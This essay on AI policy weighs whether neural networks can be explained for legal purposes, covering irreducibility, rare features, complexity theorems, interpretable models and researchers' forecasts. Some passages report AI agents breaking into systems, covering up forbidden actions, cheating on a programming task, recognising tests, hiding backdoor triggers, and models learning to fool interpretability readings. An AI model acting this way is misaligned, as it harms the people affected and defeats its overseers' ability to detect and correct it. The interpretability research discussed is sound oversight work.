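In a roadmap for AI policy, US senators wrote that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system operates. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, replied in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* that this may be too much to ask. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, which makes networks "emergent orders", like markets, crystals and brains.
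2. Emergent orders are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out what one will do with less computation than it performs itself.
3. People can't give a rational explanation of an irreducible system.
4. So people may never be able to explain neural networks perfectly, and regulations that expect them to will age badly.

The idea of irreducibility comes from Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*. A formula gives an idealised planet's position a million years from now, without anyone having to trace its path through the years between. Wolfram argues that many systems have no such formula, even some with extremely simple rules.

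One of these is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that a fixed rule fills in row by row. The first row is white except for one black cell in the middle. After that, each cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. If the left neighbour is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are white. If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111.

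The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and looks random from then on. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered a prize for settling whether it ever starts to repeat. It doesn't in the first billion steps, but nobody has proved whether it does later. The problem was still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30*, on the website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

Rule 30 is a problem for Ball's argument because nobody grew it. A person can write the rule down in a few sentences, yet its behaviour still seems irreducible. The toy network that did clock arithmetic came out of ordinary training, and researchers worked out its method. So how a system came about doesn't settle whether people can understand it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that nobody designed cells, genes or brains either. They must have seemed hopelessly complex to the first people who studied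 them, but sciences developed that let people intervene in them. That history is a reason to doubt that opacity is permanent, though the paper predicts that neural networks will take a comparable amount of effort, so it gives no reason to expect quick results.

Wolfram has better evidence for the link between training and irreducibility. For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he trained very simple systems, some of them much like cellular automata, by making a series of small random changes. They learned their tasks, but in ways that looked far too complicated to explain as a story. He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation beyond the stones. He also thinks machine learning would lose much of its power if we forced it to be understandable. He bases this expectation on small experiments, though, and doesn't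 prove that trained networks are irreducible.

Even if they are, Ball's third premise doesn't follow. To learn the colour of the middle cell in the trillionth row of Rule 30, someone may have to compute all the rows before it. But anyone can tell immediately that the pattern in that row begins and ends with a black cell. The three cells above the left edge are always white, white and black, and the three above the right edge are always black, white and white. The rule produces a black cell in both cases.

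The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, found such facts about a system known to be irreducible. Rule 110, another cellular automaton, can carry out any computation a computer can. Yet it never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. This is easy to verify, because five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells in the row above, and none of the 128 ways to colour those seven gives 01010.

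Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for rules that describe blocks of cells and ignore the details inside them. They found such rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, though the new rule wasn't always simpler than the old one. They failed to find one for Rule 30 and don't know whether they needed more computing power or there is a deeper reason.

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, and in the paragraph after the passage that Ball quotes, he calls this an important loophole. For example, physicists have laws about gases even though nobody can follow every molecule. Wolfram isn't sure that the pockets in neural networks will have anything to do with what people care about, but some clearly do, since researchers have already traced stray Russian answers to faulty training examples.

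An applicant who is refused a loan doesn't need a shortcut to the network's output, because the lender has already run the network and can run it again with a different income figure. Irreducibility doesn't prevent this or make it require a lot of computation.

It is a more serious obstacle to a claim about every possible input. A regulator who asks whether a model will ever help someone make a weapon is in much the same position as the people studying Rule 30's middle column, who have a billion reassuring cases and no proof. The missing pattern in Rule 110 shows that such proofs sometimes exist, but nobody can count on finding one.

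Ball's conclusion is fairly modest, since he allows that imperfect explanations may satisfy regulators and lawyers. Existing laws mostly require no more than that. Under Regulation B's commentary, for instance, a lender is expected to give no more than about four reasons.

### Coffee shops in San Francisco

Ball also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who raised a different worry in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. Olah's team had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million arrows, or features. Some stood for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and which streets crossed. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion, and most of them would be much rarer in the training text.

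An autoencoder learns a feature from examples. Suppose a particular coffee shop comes up once in a billion words, and researchers train their autoencoder on ten billion. The coffee shop will appear about ten times, and the autoencoder will probably use its limited list of arrows for something more common. Olah compared such features to dark matter. If most features are this rare, most of what a network has learned will stay invisible.

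The argument depends on how much computation today's methods need. Olah wrote that it may be impossible to find the rarest features "barring significant breakthroughs", and left open whether someone would invent a method orders of magnitude more efficient. Researchers have since learned to turn activations into sentences, and Goodfire's findings about neurons suggest that they may not need a separate list of arrows. But neither advance shows that researchers can find the rarest features.

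For several legal purposes, researchers don't need to find a model's rare features. Olah thinks these features matter less because they are uncommon. A city that publishes the main considerations behind its housing model can ignore features that come up once in a billion words. If an applicant suspects that the name of a coffee shop in her letter counted against her, the lender can delete the name and rerun the application without knowing which feature represents it. But a regulator looking for a backdoor does need to find rare features, because an attacker will choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident.

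### "Structural and enduring"

In the political science paper *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls opacity "a structural and enduring property" of large models. The paper is about how countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by auditing and certifying systems that the United States and China can't verify for each other. Tran argues that models are too large and complicated for simple causal explanations, and that companies and governments benefit from keeping them opaque. Tran concludes that regulators have to rely on procedures such as audits and disclosure.

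The technical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Tran says predictions are not reproducible because models choose their outputs partly at random, but a developer who records the random numbers can normally reproduce the output. Tran also mentions a model that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background, as an example of how far a network's reasoning can be from ours. But people discovered that the model was relying on the snow, which is a good explanation and showed them both that the model was bad and why.

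Tran is more convincing about incentives. Leading companies withhold their designs and code, citing both safety and competition. According to Tran, Article 78 of the EU's AI Act permits disclosure only when "strictly necessary" and doesn't define the phrase.

But laws can change incentives. If carmakers saved money by leaving out seat belts, that would be a reason to require them. Similarly, if companies gain from not understanding their models, or from not telling anyone what they understand, that is a reason to make them investigate and disclose. The Court of Justice weakened one of these incentives when it ruled that Dun & Bradstreet couldn't simply plead trade secrecy. Tran may be right that procedures are regulators' best tool for now, but the evidence about incentives can't show that opacity is permanent.

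### Five facts out of 23

Computer scientists have proved that some explanations are extremely hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies models that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other facts are. For example, if a lender's network refuses everyone who has missed two payments and has no savings, those two facts are a sufficient reason for refusing any such applicant.

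Barceló and colleagues study the problem of deciding, for a given network, case and number k, whether there is a sufficient reason that contains at most k facts. They prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the plain kind of network that scored the loan applicant. It is therefore among the hardest problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Here the choice is a set of facts, and the responses are all the ways to fill in the rest. Nearly all computer scientists believe no method can solve every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems get larger.

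A lender whose network used 23 yes-or-no facts could still test every combination to find out whether some set of five facts is enough to determine the network's decision. There are 33,649 ways to pick five facts and 262,144 ways to fill in the other 18, so the search would take about 8.8 billion runs, which is feasible for a small network. With 230 facts, the number of runs would have 78 digits.

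Accepting a slightly longer reason doesn't solve the problem either. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that, for a network with n inputs, it remains hard to guarantee a reason less than roughly √n times as long as the shortest one. With 10,000 inputs, that is roughly 100 times as long. The rest of the paper is about training networks to give short reasons themselves. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that problems like finding a short reason typically get harder as models become more complex.

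These worst-case theorems show that no efficient method finds explanations for every neural network, but the networks that people actually train might be easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The theorems are therefore not enough to show that finding explanations is intractable in practice, or that the law should never demand them.

A stronger reply is that the same problem is hard even for models that people find easy to understand. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for decision trees, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Yet anyone can explain a decision tree's answer by following the branches that led to it. The facts checked along the way are a sufficient reason for the answer, although perhaps not the shortest one.

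*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, just as for neural networks, even when the method only finds the three most similar past cases and goes with the majority. Yet a loan officer could explain such a decision by showing the three old files. The difficulty of computing the shortest sufficient reason therefore can't be the only thing that makes neural networks opaque, and no law requires the shortest one.

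The results about a network's internal parts are closer to what mechanistic interpretability needs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examine circuits, which are sets of neurons that can reproduce a network's behaviour by themselves. Finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network's output for only one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to do so for every input. Researchers could translate the one-input problem into a form accepted by well-tested programs that often solve NP-complete problems in practice. As far as anyone knows, they can't do this efficiently for the every-input problem.

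Adolfi and colleagues also find easier problems that are still useful. Researchers can efficiently find a circuit if they accept unnecessary neurons in it and need to identify only one neuron that it can't do without. They can also efficiently find neurons that respond to a given concept. This fits with researchers having become much better at naming neurons than at explaining how neurons work together. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are unusually easy to analyse, since existing methods often produce unfaithful circuits. But they say their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

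Others have already made progress despite the theorems. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) remove parts of an image network one at a time, and leave a part out only if a checking program proves that the remaining circuit still closely matches the network. The proof holds across a continuous range of slightly altered images, so it covers infinitely many of them. When the researchers found circuits by the usual method of testing samples, even tiny changes to the images made those circuits stop matching the network.

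The circuits aren't always as small as possible. If two parts cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, so the procedure may keep both. An expert witness could accept this, because the circuit still contains the part that matters. The networks in these experiments are also far smaller than a leading language model, and a range of slightly altered images is much narrower than the range of text a person might type.

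### Forty-one years of reading

Suppose researchers found a complete and correct explanation of a large model, and it listed 1.3 billion features. Reading one feature per second, day and night, would take about 41 years. This suggests that even such an explanation will leave a large network opaque to people, because it will be too long for anyone to understand. Tran similarly writes that faithful accounts of models "remain cognitively inaccessible".

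Mathematicians have faced a similar problem for fifty years. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published the first major computer-assisted proof, of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*). In November 2026, Brumfiel reported on an AI-generated solution to a century-old problem, which raised the question of whether anyone will ever understand the solution (Brumfiel, 2026, *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*).

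Mathematicians can know that such a result is correct without understanding why, and a court could do much the same with a model. The patient with the missed nodule has a narrow question, so a short explanation can answer it. She would learn what she needs to know from a test that switches off the stripe-detecting pattern, even though nobody in the courtroom could describe the rest of the network.

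Some narrow questions may not have short answers, though. Suppose a lender's language model refuses an applicant because of 1,000 slight signals spread through her letter, and the four strongest together account for 2% of the result. The lender can truthfully list those four, but the applicant will learn almost nothing from them. Better interpretability wouldn't help, because the full reason is 1,000 items long. This seems the most plausible way for opacity to last in lending, at least for models of this kind. A legislator who finds that unacceptable can still forbid lenders to use such models, provided the lenders have an alternative.

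### A model on an index card

Rudin argues in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for US senators, that simple models can often match the accuracy of complex ones on tabular data, meaning data in columns rather than raw data such as photographs and speech. Tabular problems usually concern something uncertain, such as whether a borrower will default. If one in ten people with identical files will default because of an illness or a divorce that hasn't happened yet, no model can tell which one it will be. This limits how accurate even the most elaborate network can get, and a simple model can often reach the same limit.

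One of Rudin's examples is 2HELPS2B, a model that predicts seizures in critically ill patients. Neurologists add up points for certain features in measurements of the patient's brain, and the total corresponds to a level of risk. The model fits on an index card. Rudin's laboratory developed it with neurologists, and she reports that it is as accurate as any black box that could be built from the same data. Her other main example is a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they didn't believe that an interpretable model could be accurate. Newer algorithms have produced models for the same data that are as accurate as deep learning and also fit on an index card.

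Based on these results, Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless it is impossible to build an equally accurate interpretable model. This rule wouldn't depend on progress in interpretability research, but somebody would have to decide how hard a company must look for such a model before it may say that none exists.

Rudin's evidence is strong for bail, credit scores and many medical decisions, but weaker when the data are raw. In 2HELPS2B, trained neurologists do the difficult part by turning a brain recording into a few facts. For images, she offers ProtoPNet, a neural network that identifies birds. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of typical birds of each species, scores each comparison and adds up the scores. A person can see that it matched a wing in the photograph to a sparrow's wing. But the scores come from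 a neural network, so it may not be clear what made the two wings similar.

The evidence does not extend to large language models. Rudin lists language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models, and her statement gives no example of an interpretable model that can do what large language models do. Her exception would therefore let people use them.

A lender could still use the language model without letting it make the decision. The model could extract facts from the applicant's letter, such as two years in the same job, and the applicant could correct any mistakes before the lender applied a scoring table. This would work much like 2HELPS2B, with the language model in the neurologists' place. It would also fit another of Rudin's exceptions, which covers cases where people can easily check a model's result. This approach wouldn't work for a general-purpose assistant,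 because people use it for tasks that nobody has listed in advance.

### One decision or every input

None of these arguments shows that the cause of a particular harm must stay hidden. Because the event has already happened, experts with access can rerun the model on the same input and change one thing at a time, and the computational problems are easier for one input than for all inputs. People contesting a decision are in a similar position, unless the model based its answer on so many slight signals that a letter could not accurately convey them. Rudin's index cards mostly remove that exception for decisions based on tabular data.

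Public accountability depends mainly on purposes, error rates and broad considerations, and rare features hardly matter for these. A legislature can also change the incentives that Tran describes.

The case for lasting opacity is strongest when a regulator wants a guarantee that a powerful general-purpose model will never do something dangerous. Irreducibility, rare features and the hardness of checking every input all make such a guarantee difficult, and no readable model can replace the general-purpose one. These obstacles don't prove that a guarantee is impossible, because people can sometimes prove that a complicated system will never do a certain thing, as with the missing pattern in Rule 110. But a legislator has much less reason to expect such a guarantee than to expect an accurate explanation of why a model refused one loan.

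## When do researchers expect to read models reliably?

Legislators have to guess when people will learn to read large models, if they ever do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects it between 2030 and 2035. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Leo Gao of OpenAI and Nick Cammarata of Goodfire have also said how optimistic they are, but haven't named a year. The four disagree less than they seem to, because each has a different achievement in mind.

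### A brain scan for models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei bets strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls an "MRI for AI". The scan would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick the model into breaking its rules. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. Amodei also gives Anthropic an earlier goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

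He had some grounds for optimism. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion. In a separate exercise, one team planted a problem in a model and asked others to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

Amodei didn't promise that his proposed scan of AI models would find everything. He also worried that it would come too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

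Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, sounded much gloomier five months later. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". He added that the field had already achieved useful things. He therefore expects that guarantees will probably never come, but his forecast leaves room for a scan that finds many problems and misses others.

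### An interpretable GPT-1

In late 2025, Gao responded to the pessimists with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends full understanding as a goal. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. He compares today's partial methods to fixing broken software by switching settings until it works. The fix may hold, but you don't know why, so you can't tell when it will fail. He expects future AI to look very different from current models, and thinks safety methods are more likely to keep working on future AI if we know why they work.

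Nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but Gao proposes ways to measure progress towards it. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and see whether the model performs as well as before. They can also disable everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests that he and others could think of, but weaker tests showed progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team had trained new models designed to have simple circuits, which is easier than explaining an existing model.

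Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. He gives no date and concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible". He argues that the payoff would be large enough to justify the attempt, and someone could accept that argument and still expect the attempt to fail.

One commenter on Gao's essay called the goal unattainable, partly because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Even a perfect answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate it. This is a good objection to expecting perfect answers, but courts and regulators regularly accept imperfect ones. Another commenter was more hopeful, and thought researchers should call an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of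 AI labour. Ten years is close to the later end of Amodei's range.

### "Far better than I'd feared"

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). After years of pessimism, he concluded that most neurons have one main function and wrote that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability "may be far better than I'd feared", though he labelled the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons directly without first untangling them, which could save years, though he doesn't estimate how many.

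*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far. He doesn't consider the work a full solution, and he thinks it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Nanda's reaction therefore contradicts Cammarata less than the headlines suggested.

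| Forecaster | Date | Claim | What would count as success | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | April 2025 | Strong bet on an "MRI for AI" | A scan that very probably finds a wide range of problems | 2030 to 2035 |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | April 2025 | A goal rather than a prediction | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 |
| Nanda | September 2025 | Full understanding is probably out of reach, but partial tools work | Tools that help with particular safety problems | Some exist already |
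| Gao | Late 2025 | Full understanding is worth a big bet | Explanations that pass strict tests, starting with GPT-1 | None |
| Cammarata | October 2026 | The outlook may be far better than feared | People can read a network's own neurons and circuits | None |

None of the four gave a probability for a claim that could later be checked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that did. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning a correct and understandable account of its internal decision-making. Only 20% of those who answered thought the chance was better than even.

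This question is unusually close to what someone refused a loan would want to know. But most of the respondents were not interpretability specialists, and they answered before researchers could turn activations into sentences. The question also doesn't specify how to check in 2028 whether the reasons were true, so people looking at the same systems could disagree about which forecasts were right.

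### What the laboratories chose to work on

Researchers also show what they expect by how they spend their time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of very capable AI, choose those it was best placed to solve, and measure its progress by experiment. In a talk given at about the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a case from Anthropic. Researchers there were studying a model that could recognise when it was being tested, and found that pushing its activations in one direction worked better than more complex methods.

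Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so by mid-2028 at the latest. It is also trying to describe models' thinking at several levels of detail. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

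These changes suggest that two of the best-equipped teams in the world don't expect full understanding soon enough to plan around it. The changes are much weaker evidence about whether it will ever come. Suppose a team believes that full understanding is 90% likely but ten years away, and that a useful monitoring tool would take one year to build. If its employer's models are already misbehaving, the team may well build the tool first, and it might do the same if it thought full understanding was only 10% likely.

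DeepMind's change is better evidence of pessimism than Anthropic's, because Nanda had separately said that he saw no path to the larger goal. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern how urgently people need the tools. They also give some cause for optimism, since there would be little point in assigning interpretability researchers to investigate incidents if their methods were useless.

Researchers' choices about what to work on may also affect when they can read models reliably. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do it. If that's right, teams that only take on problems with a foreseeable use may never make the discovery that full understanding depends on. The pessimists' forecast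 would then come true because fewer people were working towards full understanding.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports, however, that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders talked to Goodfire several times while staff were struggling to understand the security breaches of summer 2026. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to the article. A company that considers paying more than $5 billion presumably expects something useful, although the acquisition would also have brought in Goodfire's staff and kept them from competitors.

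### Four weeks before 2027

Anthropic's 2027 goal is hard to assess because Amodei didn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems". The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2027" strictly means by the end of 2026 but could be read generously as by the end of 2027.

Anthropic has shown that it can set a more precise research goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, promised a report comparing the two sets of findings, and said it was moderately confident of success. It declared the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own work, but outsiders at least know what comparison to ask about.

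A similar test for the 2027 goal might use 200 copies of a model. Researchers would plant a different problem in each of 100 copies and leave the rest alone. Auditors would then examine all 200 with interpretability tools, without knowing which copies had problems. To detect "most" problems, they would have to find at least 51 of the 100. To do so "reliably", they would also have to raise few false alarms and get about the same result when they repeated the test.

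No published result comes close to this goal. At the 15% success rate of the hidden-motive trial, auditors would find about 15 of the hundred problems. Many problems are easier to find, though, and the same tools helped to explain the stray Russian answers and revealed that a model had cheated on a programming task. The score would depend heavily on which problems the researchers planted. If they include many that a model has learned to hide, the goal is clearly unmet in December 2026 and looks unlikely to be met by the end of 2027.

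The investigation of the summer's most serious incident also shows how far interpretability is from routine use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. For *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report, and found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

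Henry concludes that nobody read the model, which doesn't prove that nobody could have. That is fair, and the incident happened at a different company from the one that set the goal. But Henry also quotes the DeepMind team's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated surroundings. So investigators with full access might not have learned much more.

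Anthropic's new priorities may bring the goal closer. Lindsey's team wants to catch misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Both would help detect problems more directly than a complete list of a model's parts.

### Faster researchers and faster models

Amodei based his estimate of 5 to 10 years on the field's "current trajectory", and AI may be changing that trajectory. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building AI. Goodfire's agents have done interpretability research, and Cammarata wants to use AI systems to test explanations on a much larger scale.

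Agents work best when a program can score their results, as it can with Gao's tests. Goodfire's experiment with simulated activations resembled the first of these tests, and thousands of agents could work nonstop to improve on its result. But a better score doesn't always mean a better explanation, as the garbled text from Anthropic's early autoencoders showed. People would still have to check whether the agents' findings were true, and this may become the slowest part of the work.

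The same agents can also help build new models. Suppose researchers need 18 months to adapt their tools to a new kind of model, and developers introduce a new kind every 12 months. If AI doubles the speed of both groups, researchers need nine months and developers six, so the tools are still out of date. AI brings reliable interpretability closer only if it speeds up interpretability research more than model development.

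Model size keeps changing, and good results on a small model don't guarantee equally good ones on a large model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each had to keep active at every token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many at each token. Checking how every pair of those neurons interacted would mean checking about 400 times as many pairs. The work might not grow that fast, because the important neurons may form groups that people can study together.

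Developers also change how models are designed, which could make existing interpretability tools less useful. testingthewaters thinks at least some of Goodfire's work should carry over to the leading companies' secret designs, perhaps until fully recurrent models become normal. A recurrent model passes its internal state from one step to the next, so it could carry reasoning forward without writing it down. Tools that read one activation at a time might then capture only a fragment of that reasoning. Gao's insistence on general understanding looks more sensible given this possibility, because a principle that holds across designs would still be useful when a particular tool stopped working.

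Governments and companies can also influence the date. In 2025 Amodei argued that if the United States were one or two years ahead of China, it could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up. Anthropic reports that he now wants developers to coordinate on the pace of progress. A slowdown would give researchers longer to study each model before the next one replaced it, though they wouldn't necessarily understand GPT-1 any sooner.

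### Reliable enough for what?

Existing tools can already help a borrower contest some loan refusals if the lender cooperates. She doesn't need any of the advances that the forecasters disagree about, and Nanda's pessimism doesn't extend to the existing tools. The survey's 20% figure suggests that these tools may not become dependable and cheap enough for ordinary users by 2028. Public accountability depends even less on which forecasters are right.

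Anthropic's timeline of 6 to 18 months matters most to someone who has to prove in court what caused a harm. Tracing one bad action to its cause is one of the problems Lindsey's team has chosen, and Nanda's objection to guarantees doesn't apply to it. If the work goes well, developers may be able to produce solid evidence about some incidents by mid-2028. A claimant without access to the model might have to wait longer.

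Amodei's scan would suit a regulator who wants to find dangers that tests miss, but researchers disagree about it. Amodei expects the scan to be reliable by 2035. Gao doubts that methods will keep working on new models unless people know why those methods work, and Nanda would rather have a tool that demonstrably helps with one problem than wait for one that diagnoses everything. A legislator who plans for such a scan in the early 2030s is relying on the prediction of one person who is informed but has a stake in the outcome.

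None of the forecasters promises regulators proof that a model contains nothing dangerous. Nanda doesn't expect it, Gao thinks the understanding it would require may be impossible, and Cammarata doesn't claim to have a full solution. Even Amodei, the most confident about dates, promises only a scan that will probably find what is wrong.

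## What does it cost if the law guesses wrong?

If legislators write rules that assume neural networks will stay opaque, and researchers then learn to interpret them, people miss out on explanations and protection. Legislators can also make the opposite mistake and demand interpretations that researchers never learn to produce. That mistake causes trouble sooner, because companies have to respond to a duty they can't meet.

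### Top marks for copying the output

France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, grades explanations of AI models, with level 4 the highest. A bank reaches level 4 by reproducing the model's behaviour exactly, and doesn't have to understand the model's inner workings in full detail. Télécom Paris' *The ACPR’s guidelines on explainability* quotes a passage saying that such understanding "may prove impossible for certain models, typically deep neural networks".

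This is a fair allowance while nobody can read such networks. But if someone invented a tool that could read them, a bank that paid for it would get the same top grade as a bank that only went on reproducing outputs.

The tool might pay for itself in other ways, for example by helping the bank make fewer bad loans. But the law creates much of the demand for explanations. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. He gave the example of mortgages, where the law keeps out models that people can't explain. If legislators excused mortgage lenders from explaining their decisions, they would remove one of the main reasons to buy such a tool.

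Safeguards that made sense for unreadable models can also last too long. The human approval that Stanovsky and colleagues propose for high-risk uses would apply "barring major technological advances". If a statute included that exception, somebody would have to decide when an advance was major enough. Suppose a country's hospitals run 2 million lung scans a year through software, and radiologists spend three minutes approving each result, or 100,000 hours a year in total. If better tools made the approvals pointless in 2032 and legislators didn't change the rule until 2037, radiologists would have spent half a million hours on them.

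### Forty per cent driving history

Some financial rules already require more understanding than companies have. The United Arab Emirates' central bank has standards that require a bank to treat a model bought from another company as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, compares this rule with those of other countries. It also cites a British survey in which half the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. A British supervisor who enforced the Emirati rule strictly would have to object to many models that work well.

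The loss from avoiding opaque models depends on how good the alternatives are. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) measured this loss for consumer loans in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They used credit records to train a complicated scoring model on over 200,000 borrowers, with more than 500 facts about each. A lender free to use any such model would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a very simple model would have narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

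Blattner and colleagues then let the lender keep a complicated model, as long as a short summary of it satisfied the regulator. This cut the gap to 0.9 points. When the summary focused on the facts most closely related to differences between the groups, the gap almost disappeared. The regulator therefore got more of what it wanted with a model it couldn't fully read than with a fully readable one.

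This doesn't refute Rudin, because the simple model was a linear formula with a few variables, cruder than her index cards. But it supports the researcher Sayash Kapoor, who warns in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that we can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless we fully understand its internals.

Companies that don't want to give up their models can send poor explanations instead, like the uninformative letters sent to people who are refused loans. Regulators may encourage this. In 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested that supervisors could allow complex AI if insurers also use explanation tools such as LIME or Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. One of its examples is a letter telling a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and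 her location 20%.

The association does mention that these tools have limitations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a small change in the input can drastically alter the explanations, and that there is no accepted way to check whether the explanations are correct. A customer who reads "40%" has no reason to suspect these problems.

A regulator who trusts a faulty interpretability tool could do more harm than a customer who does. Suppose a regulator lifts limits on what a company's model can do because the company shows that a tool found nothing dangerous. If the tool doesn't work, the public has lost a real safeguard. Even a reliable tool can become unreliable if developers use its readings to train the model, because the model may learn to produce reassuring readings instead of behaving better.

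Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want regulators to train their staff to assess explanations, and they warn that even readable models can be hard to understand. They would also let banks use a model that falls slightly short on explainability if it performs clearly better than simpler ones, provided the bank tests it often and is ready to stop using it quickly. This limits the harm if the law expects too much of interpretability, though somebody still has to judge how far short a model falls.

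### What would the law ask for?

Amodei hopes for a reliable scan of AI models, but in April 2025 he argued that governments shouldn't require one yet. He wrote that the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

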